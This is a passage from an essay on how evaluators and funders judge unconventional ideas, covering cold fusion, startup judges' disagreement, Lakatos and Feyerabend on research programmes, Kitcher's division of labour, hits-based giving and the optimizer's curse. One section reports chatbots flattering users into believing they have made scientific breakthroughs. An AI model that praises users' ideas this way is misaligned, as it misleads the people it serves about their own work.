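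Fleischmann and Pons did much worse on the stronger signs. Fusion on that scale should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone standing nearby, and they had no good explanation for why it had not. An obvious test was to run the same apparatus with ordinary water. When a chemist asked about this at a meeting in April, Pons gave no clear result.

The claim was easy to test, although the first tests were confusing. A group at Georgia Tech reported neutrons, then withdrew the report within days because its detector had been reacting to heat. On May 1, researchers from Caltech told the American Physical Society that they had found no sign of fusion in careful experiments, and in November a panel advising the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence for it. Fleischmann and Pons continued the work for years. A funder who waited six weeks would have known about the Georgia Tech retraction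 and the Caltech results, but Utah's legislature voted on April 7 to provide $5 million.

### Disagreement among judges

Hardy saw what others had missed in Ramanujan, and Paul Graham saw more in Airbnb than Fred Wilson did. Gius tested whether such disagreement is a good sign, using data from 67 competitions in which 1,054 judges scored 2,650 startups from 1 to 7. At least three judges separately scored each startup using the same materials, and Gius measured disagreement by the standard deviation of their scores. As with grant reviewers, most of the variation in scores (62 percent) came from judges disagreeing about the same startup.

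Among startups with the same average score, those that divided the judges more tended to do better. A 20 percent increase in disagreement was associated with about a third more funding and a 2 percentage point higher chance of a successful exit. To compare disagreement with the average score, the table restates Gius's estimates for a typical difference between startups (one standard deviation) in each measure.

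| Outcome by 2023 | More disagreement | Higher average score |
|---|---|---|
| Funding raised | 2.2 times as much | 3.3 times as much |
| Chance of at least $1 million in yearly revenue | +5 points | +9 points |
| Estimated chance of a sale or stock market listing | +4 points | +14 points |
| Rank in Crunchbase, a startup database | +2 percentiles | +10 percentiles |

The average score is the better guide on every measure, so a funder should not prefer a divisive startup with poor scores to one that everybody likes. About 62 percent of the startups with revenue data earned at least $1 million. Raising that share by 5 percentage points multiplies the odds of earning that much by only about 1.3.

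Disagreement predicted success mainly for unusual ideas. Gius used a language model to measure how much each startup's description differed from the most similar one in the sample. In the less distinctive half, disagreement had no significant relation to revenue, exits or rank, presumably because it came from misunderstandings and careless scoring. In the more distinctive half, startups with one standard deviation more disagreement were about 9 percentage points more likely to reach $1 million. But Gius's estimates imply that, at an average level of disagreement, distinctive startups were about 9 points less likely to reach $1 million than ordinary ones.

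Gius explains the pattern by arguing that an idea everyone accepts gives a company no advantage over its competitors. Gius found that divisive startups were no more likely to close, which is evidence against the alternative that judges disagree about risky companies, since those fail more often as well as succeed more often. Adjusting for uneven scores made little difference, so being very strong in some respects and weak in others doesn't seem to explain the pattern either. The funding result has a simpler explanation. Many venture firms invest if a single partner is enthusiastic, which would bring money to any startup with one strong supporter. Consistent with this, Gius found that even ordinary startups raised more if they divided the judges.

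The outcome data have large gaps. Gius found only 1,060 of the startups in Crunchbase and 742 in PitchBook, another database. If startups that divided the judges and then failed were especially likely to have no profile, disagreement would look like a better sign of success than it is, and the test for risk would miss those failures. The exit measure is partly PitchBook's forecast, and the revenue figures are Crunchbase's estimates. About half the sample came from one competition in Arizona. Gius does not claim that disagreement causes success, and the version published in *Strategy Science* in 2025 also calls the link a correlation.

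Disagreement among judges also can't help identify a good idea that every judge rejects. Gius accepts that potential investors can't use it to tell extremely contrarian ideas from bad ones. A panel of Baker, Hobson and Hill would have given Ramanujan's letters uniformly low scores.

### Judging thinkers by their best ideas

People can use all these signs to decide whom to ignore. Alexander (2019), in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, argues that people ignore others too readily. He imagines a box that produces scientific hypotheses, half of which are false and the other half true and as important as relativity. Everyone would want the box, because one such discovery is well worth the work of testing two hypotheses. He thinks it might still be the most valuable object in the world even if only 1 percent of its hypotheses were true. People who produce very original ideas resemble the box, so we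 should value them for their best ideas and not dismiss them for their worst.

When tests are easy and reliable, it makes sense to test many ideas that will probably fail, because one very valuable success can make up for a thousand failures. Graham makes the same case for backing many startups. It would have been a bad mistake to dismiss Fred Hoyle's work on stars because he thought flu came from outer space, since other physicists could check that work without trusting his other claims.

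But the box is much less useful to someone who can't test what comes out of it. Suppose it produces 1,000 hypotheses, of which ten are true, and the owner's test accepts all the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. The owner ends up with ten true beliefs and about 50 false ones. Without a test, the owner would believe all 1,000, including 990 false ones. Horgan recalls that his mother, who admired Pauling, gave her children huge vitamin C pills. She was judging Pauling by his best ideas and had no way to test this one.

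Alexander recognizes part of this problem and advises caution about ideas that are harmful or that nobody can test. His policy works best for deciding whose ideas to examine, and it requires someone who is able to examine them. It also gives little help with people not yet recognized for a good idea, such as Ramanujan when he wrote to Baker and Hobson.

### Polished writing and chatbots

Evaluators with little time have often relied on presentation. Horgan could dismiss some letters from amateur physicists at a glance because they had fantastical diagrams and handwriting in several styles and colors. Suppose that 90 percent of serious researchers once wrote in fluent technical prose and only 10 percent of cranks did. Fluency then had a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of the writer being serious. If chatbots let 90 percent of cranks write that way, the ratio falls to 1, and fluency no longer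 helps evaluators tell the two groups apart.

Chatbots can also convince people that they have discovered something when they haven't. A person who once had to persuade at least one expert before hearing any praise can now get it from a chatbot in seconds. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* warns that a growing number of people wrongly believe they have made an important discovery with a large language model (LLM), and that they far outnumber those who have made one. It advises anyone who thinks they have made such a discovery to check the idea against reality, however confident they feel.

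Signs of wide reading have also become less reliable. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) describes a study in which papers written with AI help cited more diverse work, including more books, but the researchers could not tell whether the citations were appropriate. A long, varied reference list used to suggest that an author had read widely, but it may now show only that the author used a good search tool.

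Monthly submissions to arXiv, the main website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, have also nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that volunteer moderators used to have to restrain only a few people, because of the practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers. On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting everyone to two submissions a month while it improves its moderation. 闻乐 (2026) reports that arXiv had complained of thin papers and of "salami" papers, which split one piece of research into several.

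The submission cap reduces the moderators' work without helping them tell good papers from bad. It may encourage authors to send only their best work, since rejected submissions count toward the limit. But the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large group can take turns submitting.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to volunteers' available time, when researchers with AI tools can now get from one question to the next in days. Avasthi had the chatbot Claude organize a list of complaints into a post, then argued with Claude and revised the draft. The post makes a serious argument, which suggests that neither signs of AI use nor fluent prose are good grounds for judging someone's work. Liam Price didn't understand the Erdős problem that ChatGPT solved for him, but Lean could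 check the proof. Most papers on arXiv have no such check, and moderators who can no longer judge them by their style have to spend more time evaluating their claims.

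## Ideas worth pursuing before they are worth believing

Most signs of informed dissent bear on whether an idea is true, but people can work on an idea, or fund the work, without believing it. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished *accepting* a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from *pursuing* it, which means spending time developing and testing it. An idea that is probably false can still be *pursuit-worthy*, meaning that it deserves time and money for investigation.

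Suppose two ideas about batteries would each cost $1 million to test. The first has a 5 percent chance of being true and would be worth $100 million if true, so testing it brings in $5 million on average, five times the cost. The second has a 60 percent chance of being true, but it would improve existing batteries only slightly and be worth $1 million, so testing it brings in $600,000 on average, less than the cost. A sensible person would have more confidence in the second idea but work on the first. If the first idea cost $10 million to test, it would not be worth pursuing either, though it would be just as likely to be true.

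Laudan judged research traditions, which are families of theories with shared assumptions and methods, by the problems they solve. He thought scientists should accept the theories that solve the most problems. But according to *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (Von Eckardt, 1990), he also held that it is rational to pursue a tradition if it is progressing faster than any of its rivals. Suppose an old tradition has solved 200 problems and solves two more each year, while a new one has solved ten and solves five more each year. Scientists should then accept the old tradition's theories, but they have good reason to work on the new one.

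Von Eckardt criticizes the rule, focusing on whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. The rule can't be applied to a completely new idea, which has no rate of progress yet. A young tradition may also progress quickly because it is solving the easy problems first. And the rule gives only a sufficient reason to pursue something, so a funder can't use it to decide what to refuse.

### Lakatos on progress and decline

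Imre Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, offered a more detailed way to judge unfinished work. He assessed research programs, each a series of theories built on the same basic claims. A program's supporters decide not to give up these claims, which are its *hard core*. When observations conflict with the program's predictions, they instead change its *protective belt* of other assumptions. The hard core of Newton's program was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. If a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newton's followers could suppose that an unknown planet was pulling on it, or revise their assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light.

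Lakatos accepted this because he thought every theory faces contrary evidence from the start. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, could not properly explain the Moon's motion when he published it. A program is *progressive* if its changes predict new facts and observers confirm at least some of them. It is *degenerating* if its supporters only patch up failures or explain facts that a rival predicted first. Newton's program was progressive partly because Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet, which came back in 1758, after both men had died.

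The same kind of change can succeed or fail. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet caused irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and observers found Neptune close to where he predicted. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it does not exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. The irregularity was already well known by then. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* reports that Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar argued that a known fact should count in a program's favor if nobody designed the program to explain it.

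### Prout's hypothesis

In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that all atoms are made of hydrogen atoms. If so, the atomic weight of every pure element should be a whole number, with hydrogen counting as 1. But chlorine's weight was measured at about 35.5. Prout's supporters kept his central claim and argued that chemists were weighing impure samples. They developed better methods of purification, but some of the weights still weren't whole numbers.

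In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas concluded from very exact measurements that the hypothesis had no foundation. Another chemist, Marignac, accepted the measurements but replied that imperfect methods might still explain them. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were really averages. He was right, but the theories he built on this idea failed. Ernest Rutherford's school worked out only after 1910 that atoms of one element can behave alike chemically and still differ in weight. About three quarters of chlorine atoms weigh about 35 and the rest about 37, which gives an average of about 35.5.

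This discovery made much careful work look unimportant. Frederick Soddy, one of the scientists behind it, compared the old measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty. *The Pumpkin Hour in Science* (Petrosyan, 2022) describes how this happened to the work of the chemist Theodore Richards, who had built a thirty-year career on measuring atomic weights.

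An idea can be largely true and still not be worth pursuing with the methods available. Lakatos concludes that there was never a rational reason to eliminate Prout's program, but that does not mean it deserved money in 1860. Its supporters were trying to purify chlorine chemically, and no chemical method of the time could separate atoms that behave alike in reactions. The solution came from a distant field, the study of radioactivity. More money for purification might have improved chemistry in other ways, but it would not have vindicated Prout.

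Lakatos also admits that he tidied up the history. Prout denied any contrary evidence and claimed that chlorine's weight was exactly 36. Prout never set out the program that Lakatos credits to his supporters, so even the program's content became clear only in hindsight.

Other programs give an early sign of their value. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom contradicted the accepted theory of electromagnetism, which made it hard to believe as it stood. But it predicted that hydrogen would emit light at wavelengths nobody had reported. By Lakatos's account, Theodore Lyman found one series of them in 1914, and other physicists found two more in 1922 and 1924. Within a year, a funder using Lakatos's standard would have had good reason to support Bohr.

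### Feyerabend's objection

Funders also need to know when to give up on a program that has stalled. Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that Lakatos's standard cannot tell them. His argument, with a step he added in *Against Method* (1975), runs as follows:

1. New theories usually have many faults, and some improve, so it is unwise to reject them at once.
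2. A degenerating program may also recover.
3. Lakatos therefore lets scientists wait, but he sets no time limit.
4. If he set one, the argument for waiting would apply again. Someone who may wait ten years can ask why they may not wait eleven.
5. Without a time limit, nobody knows when to apply the standard.
6. Therefore, the standard condemns nothing until history has passed judgment.

Feyerabend called such standards a "verbal ornament". In a passage from *Against Method* quoted in the blog post *Feyerabend 16* (2018), he adds that any choice a scientist makes is then rational, because the standards permit every choice. *The Anarchist and the Hockey Stick* quotes him as saying that the conflict between Galileo's moving Earth and the apparent facts might last "decades or even centuries".

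The second premise is true, as Prout's case shows. The fourth is weaker, because waiting costs money and every year without a success is evidence. Suppose a sound program has a 20 percent chance each year of confirming a new prediction, an unsound one has a 2 percent chance, and the two are equally likely at the start. After ten years without a success, the chance that the program is sound falls to about 12 percent. After twenty years, it is below 2 percent. The decline has no natural cutoff, but a funder who compares the falling chance with the cost of another year will eventually stop. The right time to stop differs from program to program, so Lakatos did not need a single limit for all of them.

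However, the funder needs a basis for the 20 percent figure. Nobody in 1860 could have said how often Prout's hypothesis should produce successes if it was right.

### Lakatos's reply

Feyerabend and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn had made similar complaints, and Lakatos answered that both were confusing appraising a research program with advising scientists what to do. He thought a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating program even after a rival had overtaken it, but must not deny its poor public record. Playing a risky game can be rational, he wrote, but "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk".

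Despite this freedom, Lakatos thought that editors should refuse papers that only reassert a degenerating program's position or explain away the evidence against it, and that research foundations should refuse to fund the program. He accepted that these decisions require common sense and that people must be able to appeal against them.

On this reply, evaluators can test a program's supporters before the outcome is known by asking them to list its failed predictions. A supporter who lists them, admits the odds are poor and carries on is knowingly gambling, while one who denies clear failures is self-deceived, even if the program later recovers.

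The reply helps less in deciding what to fund. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Feyerabend's objection as a dilemma. If funders act on Lakatos's standard, they will end some programs that would have recovered. If nobody acts on it, Lakatos is like a police force that can judge people's behavior but never arrest anyone. Lakatos accepts the first problem when he tells foundations to refuse funding. This does more harm in fields like particle physics, where researchers may need an accelerator, than in mathematics, where they can continue without a grant.

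Funders could accept that drawback if programs with good records usually later outperformed those with bad ones. Lakatos did not try to measure whether they did. He acknowledged that his method needed a further principle to connect a program's score with the truth, and that it is very difficult to tell when a program has degenerated hopelessly. He wrote that one can be "wise" only after the event. His standard would have favored Bohr's program in 1914 over Prout's in 1860, but it could not have shown which stalled programs would recover. The encyclopedia describes the search for an answer to Feyerabend as still "very much, an open problem".

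### Kitcher on dividing the work

If every funder supported only the leading program and it turned out to be wrong, nobody would be working on the alternatives. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates this with the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, which Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry replaced in the late eighteenth century. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence gives phlogiston a score of 0.51 and Lavoisier's theory 0.49. Then an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the scores. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston until the news arrives and abandon it afterward. Each chemist is reasonable, but anyone planning for chemistry as a whole would want some people working on each theory.

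Kitcher shows how the best division depends on the numbers. Suppose that chemists can look for the structure of an important molecule by either of two methods. In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds when *n* people use it is

*p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the chance that it would succeed with unlimited people, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances add up. The table shows the results for ten chemists if *p* is 0.6 for the first method and 0.3 for the second, and *k* is 0.5 for both.

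| Chemists using the first method | Chemists using the second method | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% |
| 7 | 3 | 81% |
| 6 | 4 | 83% |
| 0 | 10 | 30% |

A chemist working alone would be twice as likely to succeed with the first method as with the second. But if all ten choose the first, the last few add almost nothing and would be more useful on the second. Dividing the work is not always better. If adding people raised a method's chance of success only a tenth as quickly, all ten should use the first.

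Selfish chemists can come close to the best division between the two methods. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. When all ten use the first method, each has about a 6 percent chance of winning. A chemist who switches to the second has about a 12 percent chance, despite its poorer prospects. Others will follow until seven are using the first method and three the second. Chemists may not spread out this way when a method needs several people before it makes any progress, because nobody gains by switching alone. A laboratory director who can move a whole team may solve that problem.

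Kitcher's model of rival theories shows how far behind a theory can be and still deserve workers. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities of the leading theory and its rival. Dividing the work is better if

*pu*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁.

Here *p* is the chance that a true theory overcomes its present difficulties when enough people work on it. The value of having everyone work on the true theory is *u*₁, and the value of having everyone work on the false one is −*u*₁. The value of settling the question after dividing the work is *u*₂. If *p* is 0.5 and *u*₂ is half of *u*₁, the work should be divided when the theories' chances of being true differ by less than 25 percentage points. Chances of 51 and 49 percent are well within this limit, but chances of 95 and 5 percent are not. The battery idea with a 5 percent chance deserved work because it would have been worth 100 times as much as its rival,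 whereas Kitcher's two theories are worth the same if true.

Laudan's distinction allows all the chemists to believe the better theory while some pursue the other. Kitcher replies that this does not remove the conflict between the individual and the group, because a lone person who wants true beliefs should also pursue the more probable theory, since developing a false theory tends to produce more false beliefs. This is a good reason not to build on an improbable theory, but a weaker reason not to test one, since a clear negative result leaves nobody with a false belief. Kitcher is right, however, that some reasons for pursuing an idea depend on what other people are doing, as when the best reason to use the second method is that six chemists are already using the first.

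A community can therefore benefit from people who judge the evidence badly. Kitcher agrees with Kuhn that the chemist Joseph Priestley was probably unreasonable to defend phlogiston for as long as he did, but thinks chemistry was no worse off for it. He also thinks it was good that a few geologists kept working on continental drift. The usefulness of such people does not show that they reasoned well. A funder can also support work on a less likely theory without believing it, and the researcher need not believe it either.

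### Whether anyone can judge pursuit-worthiness in advance

To divide the work well, a planner has to know each theory's chances of success and how quickly adding people would improve them. Kitcher defends assuming this knowledge as an idealization of the rough judgments scientists already make. The philosopher Jamie Shaw objects that Kitcher's model, like later ones by Michael Strevens and by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, relies on a doubtful assumption about how well people can foresee the content of future research.

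Shaw later developed a more general challenge from Feyerabend's ideas. People have to judge a project by the standards they have now, but the project itself, or a discovery elsewhere, may overturn those standards. The right standards would be the ones people hold after the work is done, so Shaw wrote in 2022 that "we can only determine that research is pursuitworthy in retrospect" (quoted in a University of Turku blog post, *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom*). Shaw does not conclude that all criteria are useless, and tries to identify when they make research more efficient.

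Prout's hypothesis illustrates the challenge well. Nineteenth-century chemists considered an element pure if they could not separate it further by chemical means. By that standard, Stas's measurements were strong evidence against Prout. The standard changed only because of discoveries in another field, which no one assessing the hypothesis in 1860 could have taken into account.

But the argument confuses being worth pursuing with succeeding. Another post on the Turku site, *What Should We Do in Science?*, explains why actual success cannot define whether an idea is worth pursuing. Funding agencies assess a program based on what they know, how confident they are, and which gaps they recognize in their knowledge. Like any decision, their assessment can be sound even if a later discovery proves it wrong. So Stas could have been right in 1860 to think that more work on Prout's hypothesis was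 a poor use of time.

This explains how funders can judge in advance whether an idea is worth pursuing, but they also want their judgments to predict outcomes. For ordinary research, such judgments do so slightly, as NIH reviewers' scores show. Shaw's challenge is more serious for ideas that would change the standards themselves, and reviewers may not recognize those ideas.

DiMarco and Khalifa, in *Sins of inquiry*, instead start from how people can criticize a pursuit. Some criticisms do not require predicting whether the idea is true. For example, an experiment may be unable to distinguish the idea from its rivals, or it may repeat something that has already failed. A critic in 1860 could fairly have asked Prout's supporters why another round of purification would succeed when earlier rounds had not.

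Costs are also easier to foresee than discoveries. Shaw, who proposes allocating funds by lottery, draws on the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who advised scientists to test hypotheses early if they were cheap to test, even if they were unlikely. The battery idea with a 60 percent chance of being true was not worth testing for $1 million. It would be worth testing if an engineer found a way to do so for $100,000, even though the idea would be no more likely to be true and no more valuable.

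## Funding projects that will mostly fail

A funder who supports ideas because they are worth pursuing, not because they are probably true, has to expect most of them to fail. The usual justification is *expected value*, the average of a choice's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. *Hits-Based Giving*, by Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, compares two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. The risky grant's expected value is 0.1 × 5,000, or 500 deaths prevented, so Coefficient Giving considers the two equally promising.

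A single risky grant will probably achieve nothing, but results are more predictable over many grants. A funder who makes 100 independent grants of this kind will usually have between 4 and 16 successes, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 38,000.

### The case for hits-based giving

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, argued for "hits-based giving". He was willing to back work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail, in the hope that a few enormous successes would make up for the failures. He noted the overlap with Paul Graham's ideas about startups.

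Coefficient Giving still offers much the same reasons. Philanthropists don't have to satisfy voters or shareholders, so they can support ideas that are unpopular or slow to show results. Projects with strong evidence and expert approval have probably found money already. Some of philanthropy's greatest successes began as unconventional bets.

Coefficient Giving considers whether a problem is important, whether other funders neglect it and whether progress is possible. It turns down projects if it isn't sure what success would look like, and it considers the worst plausible result as well as the best. It looks for people with strong records. It does not require its staff to agree, because it thinks compromise filters out unusual ideas. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to prefer a safer grant.

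Coefficient Giving's named successes include early support for the movement to relax zoning rules so that cities can build more housing. It also funded campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens, and it funded the protein designer David Baker, who won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its disappointments include work on gene drives, which would spread a genetic change through wild mosquitoes to fight malaria. That work has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. After COVID-19, it paid for pandemic preparedness advocacy, but most of the proposed government funding never came. Many of its science grants ended without materially advancing their fields. It names several of the people and groups behind its successes but describes its disappointments only by field, so outsiders can examine the successes much more closely.

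### The argument from past successes

Coefficient Giving uses famous philanthropic successes to argue that a portfolio with one such success and many failures would probably still have done a great deal of good per dollar. The Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, for example, led to the Green Revolution, which people now credit with saving about a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for research that led to the birth control pill, and the March of Dimes funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine.

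Whether the hits justify the failures depends on how many failures there were. Suppose a hit does as much good as 1,000 ordinary grants of the same size, and other risky grants do nothing. Risky grants then do more good on average than ordinary ones only if more than one in 1,000 is a hit. The Green Revolution shows that enormous hits are possible, but not how often they happen. A list of famous hits leaves out the failures, as the lists of rejected Nobel laureates do.

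Peter Hurford proposed a better test in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, which was to take the ten largest foundations between 1975 and 2000, add up the good done by their biggest hits, and divide it by the foundations' total spending. Hurford was sympathetic to hits-based giving but worried that its success stories reflected survivorship bias. He offered $1,500 for an answer, later raised to $2,000. In August 2017 he reported that the project was not feasible, because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants and the others' records usually began after 2000. The historical argument therefore gives funders a reason to try risky grants but doesn't let them estimate how well those grants will do.

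### The optimizer's curse

A funder that estimates each project's value directly, instead of relying on history, will usually overestimate the projects it chooses, even if its estimates are right on average.

Suppose a funder estimates the value of 100 projects. As in the example of the calibrated forecaster and the overreactor, the true values and the estimation errors each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Variances add, so the estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate averages 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. As in the earlier example, half of that is error on average, so the project's true value averages about 1.8.

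Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It can occur even when every estimate is unbiased. Projects rank highest partly because they are good and partly because the funder has overestimated them, so choosing the top one tends to select a large overestimate. If three projects are all worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The effect shrinks when some projects are clearly better than others, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. According to their 2007 correction, when true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen project falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, not 0.22.

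A funder may still have chosen well despite the curse, as Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In the example with 100 projects, the top project is worth 1.8 on average, compared with 0 for one picked at random. The funder's only mistake would be to expect it to be worth 3.5.

To correct the estimate, the funder can shrink it toward the average for comparable projects, which plays the same role as a base rate:

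corrected estimate = average + *s* × (estimate − average),

where *s* = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

In the example, *s* is one half, so an estimate of 3.5 becomes about 1.8. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) describes a similar adjustment by BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking website, which treats each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three perfect reviews then scores about 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70.

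### Why uncertain projects need more correction

When some estimates are much rougher than others, the curse can also lead a funder to choose the wrong project. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, compares 15 "grounded" projects with 15 "speculative" ones. The two groups have the same average value and the same spread, but the errors in estimates of speculative projects are four times as large. The table shows what these assumptions imply, with value in lives saved per $1 million relative to an average of 0.

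| | Grounded | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true values | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of errors | 50 | 200 |
| Average estimate for the top project | 194 | 388 |
| Shrinkage factor (*s*) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average true value of that project | 155 | 78 |

In titotal's simulations, a funder who simply took the highest estimate chose a speculative project 93 percent of the time. The top speculative project looked twice as good as the top grounded one but was actually half as good. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives.

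However, the size of the correction depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between projects. If the speculative projects' true values had a standard deviation of 400, their shrinkage factor would also be 0.8, and the best of them would be worth about four times as much as the best of the grounded projects. Skewed returns also reduce the correction to very high estimates, because such estimates are easier to believe if a few projects are that valuable. The case for hits-based giving therefore depends on speculative projects varying much more in value than safe ones, and on funders being able to see some of that variation in advance.

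Karnofsky, who wrote the GiveWell post, was more skeptical of speculative projects in 2011. GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, generally preferred strong evidence that a donation would do a lot of good over weak evidence that it would do far more. In one of his examples, the values of actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that an action is worth *X*, with an error whose standard deviation is also *X*. The corrected value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is about 0.1 if *X* is 10 and 0.01 if *X* is 100, so the more extravagant claim is worth less. This is consistent with his later view only if funders who study a neglected field closely can make their errors much smaller than the example assumes.

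Nobody observes a project's true value, so funders have to guess how much true values and estimation errors vary. According to titotal, this is part of the reason GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse. GiveWell does make some large adjustments of a similar kind, such as multiplying the estimated benefit of treating children for parasitic worms by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment.

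Funders who prefer neglected projects face a related problem, the *winner's curse*. When several contractors bid for a job, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost. Similarly, if ten funders consider a project and only one supports it, that funder may be the one that overestimated it most. The others may have been timid or known less, but a funder should find out why they refused before treating their refusal as an opportunity.

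An error like this can determine the choice between the two $1 million grants. If the risky grant's real chance of success is 5 percent instead of 10, it will prevent 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe one.

### How many grants it takes to judge a funder

Twenty grants are often too few to show whether projects that a funder gave a 10 percent chance of success really had a 5 percent chance, though in principle a funder's record should reveal this. If each of a good funder's grants has a 10 percent chance of success and each of a mediocre funder's has a 5 percent chance, then over 20 grants each, the good funder has a 12 percent chance of no successes, and the mediocre funder has a 39 percent chance of at least as many successes as the good one.

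A standard calculation gives the number of grants needed for a reliable comparison. An evaluator might accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference between equally good funders, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. These requirements correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on a bell curve, and the number of grants needed from each funder is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

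A funder that makes 20 grants a year would need more than 21 years, and the evaluator would then have to wait for the last grants to produce results. Comparing one funder with a known benchmark of 5 percent would take only about 185 grants, but Hurford found that nobody has the records to establish a benchmark. The calculation also counts all hits equally, but when returns are skewed, one very large success can matter more than the difference between a 5 percent and a 10 percent hit rate.

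### Forecasts recorded with each grant

Evaluators can check forecasts of more frequent events, since hits are too rare to count. When Open Philanthropy's staff recommend a grant, they often record forecasts, such as a 70 percent chance that an organization will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) examines the 2,850 forecasts that staff had made by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had scored 743 as true or false.

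The forecasts were fairly well calibrated overall. The main exception was forecasts above 90 percent. Only slightly more than half of those came true, but there were just eight, too few to show how overconfident the staff were. Forecasts of 10 percent or less averaged 6 percent, and 12 percent of them came true. These are the most similar to a hits-based grant, but it would take about 150 of them to reliably distinguish a true rate of 12 percent from a stated 6 percent.

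Prieto also calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21, though on very different questions. The staff judged their own uncertainty well but were much worse at telling which events would happen. They made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto thinks they could improve by spending more time on each but is unsure whether it would be worthwhile.

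Staff usually scored their own forecasts, so they may have judged ambiguous results in their own favor. They had not yet scored many of the forecasts that had come due, often because they wait until a grant is up for renewal.

A more basic problem is that some forecasts were not about a grant's results. One gave an 80 percent chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. This tests whether staff can predict their organization's opinion, which could be favorable even if the grant achieves little. A forecast that a group would win more than 20 new cage-free promises from companies is closer to the grant's real purpose. About half the forecasts looked two years ahead or less, and only 13 percent looked ahead four years or more, although a hit can take decades. However, Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that old forecasts about events at least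 ten years away were often too vague for anyone to judge their accuracy.

### Early results and changing goals

Karnofsky had doubts about estimating a project's potential long before he recommended hits-based giving. In *Trading Off Upside vs. Track Record* (2012), he cited Fred Wilson's refusal to invest in Airbnb as a warning that even people who recognize a talented team and a successful product can misjudge how big it will get. He preferred projects that get real-world feedback and can adapt to it, and he was interested in ideas that had worked on a small scale but needed more testing.

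Campaigns against keeping hens in cages provided early feedback because, within a few years, they won promises from companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. Early results are useful if they usually lead to the final goal, but these promises don't help hens if companies break them.

Goals can also change during a project, which makes it harder to say what a funder got right. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, now presents its support for David Baker's lab as a bet on using AI to model proteins. But when it published its reasons for an $11.4 million grant to Baker's institute, it said it was most interested in the potential to prevent influenza. The main goal was a vaccine against all strains of the virus, and the other was to improve Rosetta, the lab's protein design software. The funder mentioned deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, only as something the resulting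 data might make useful.

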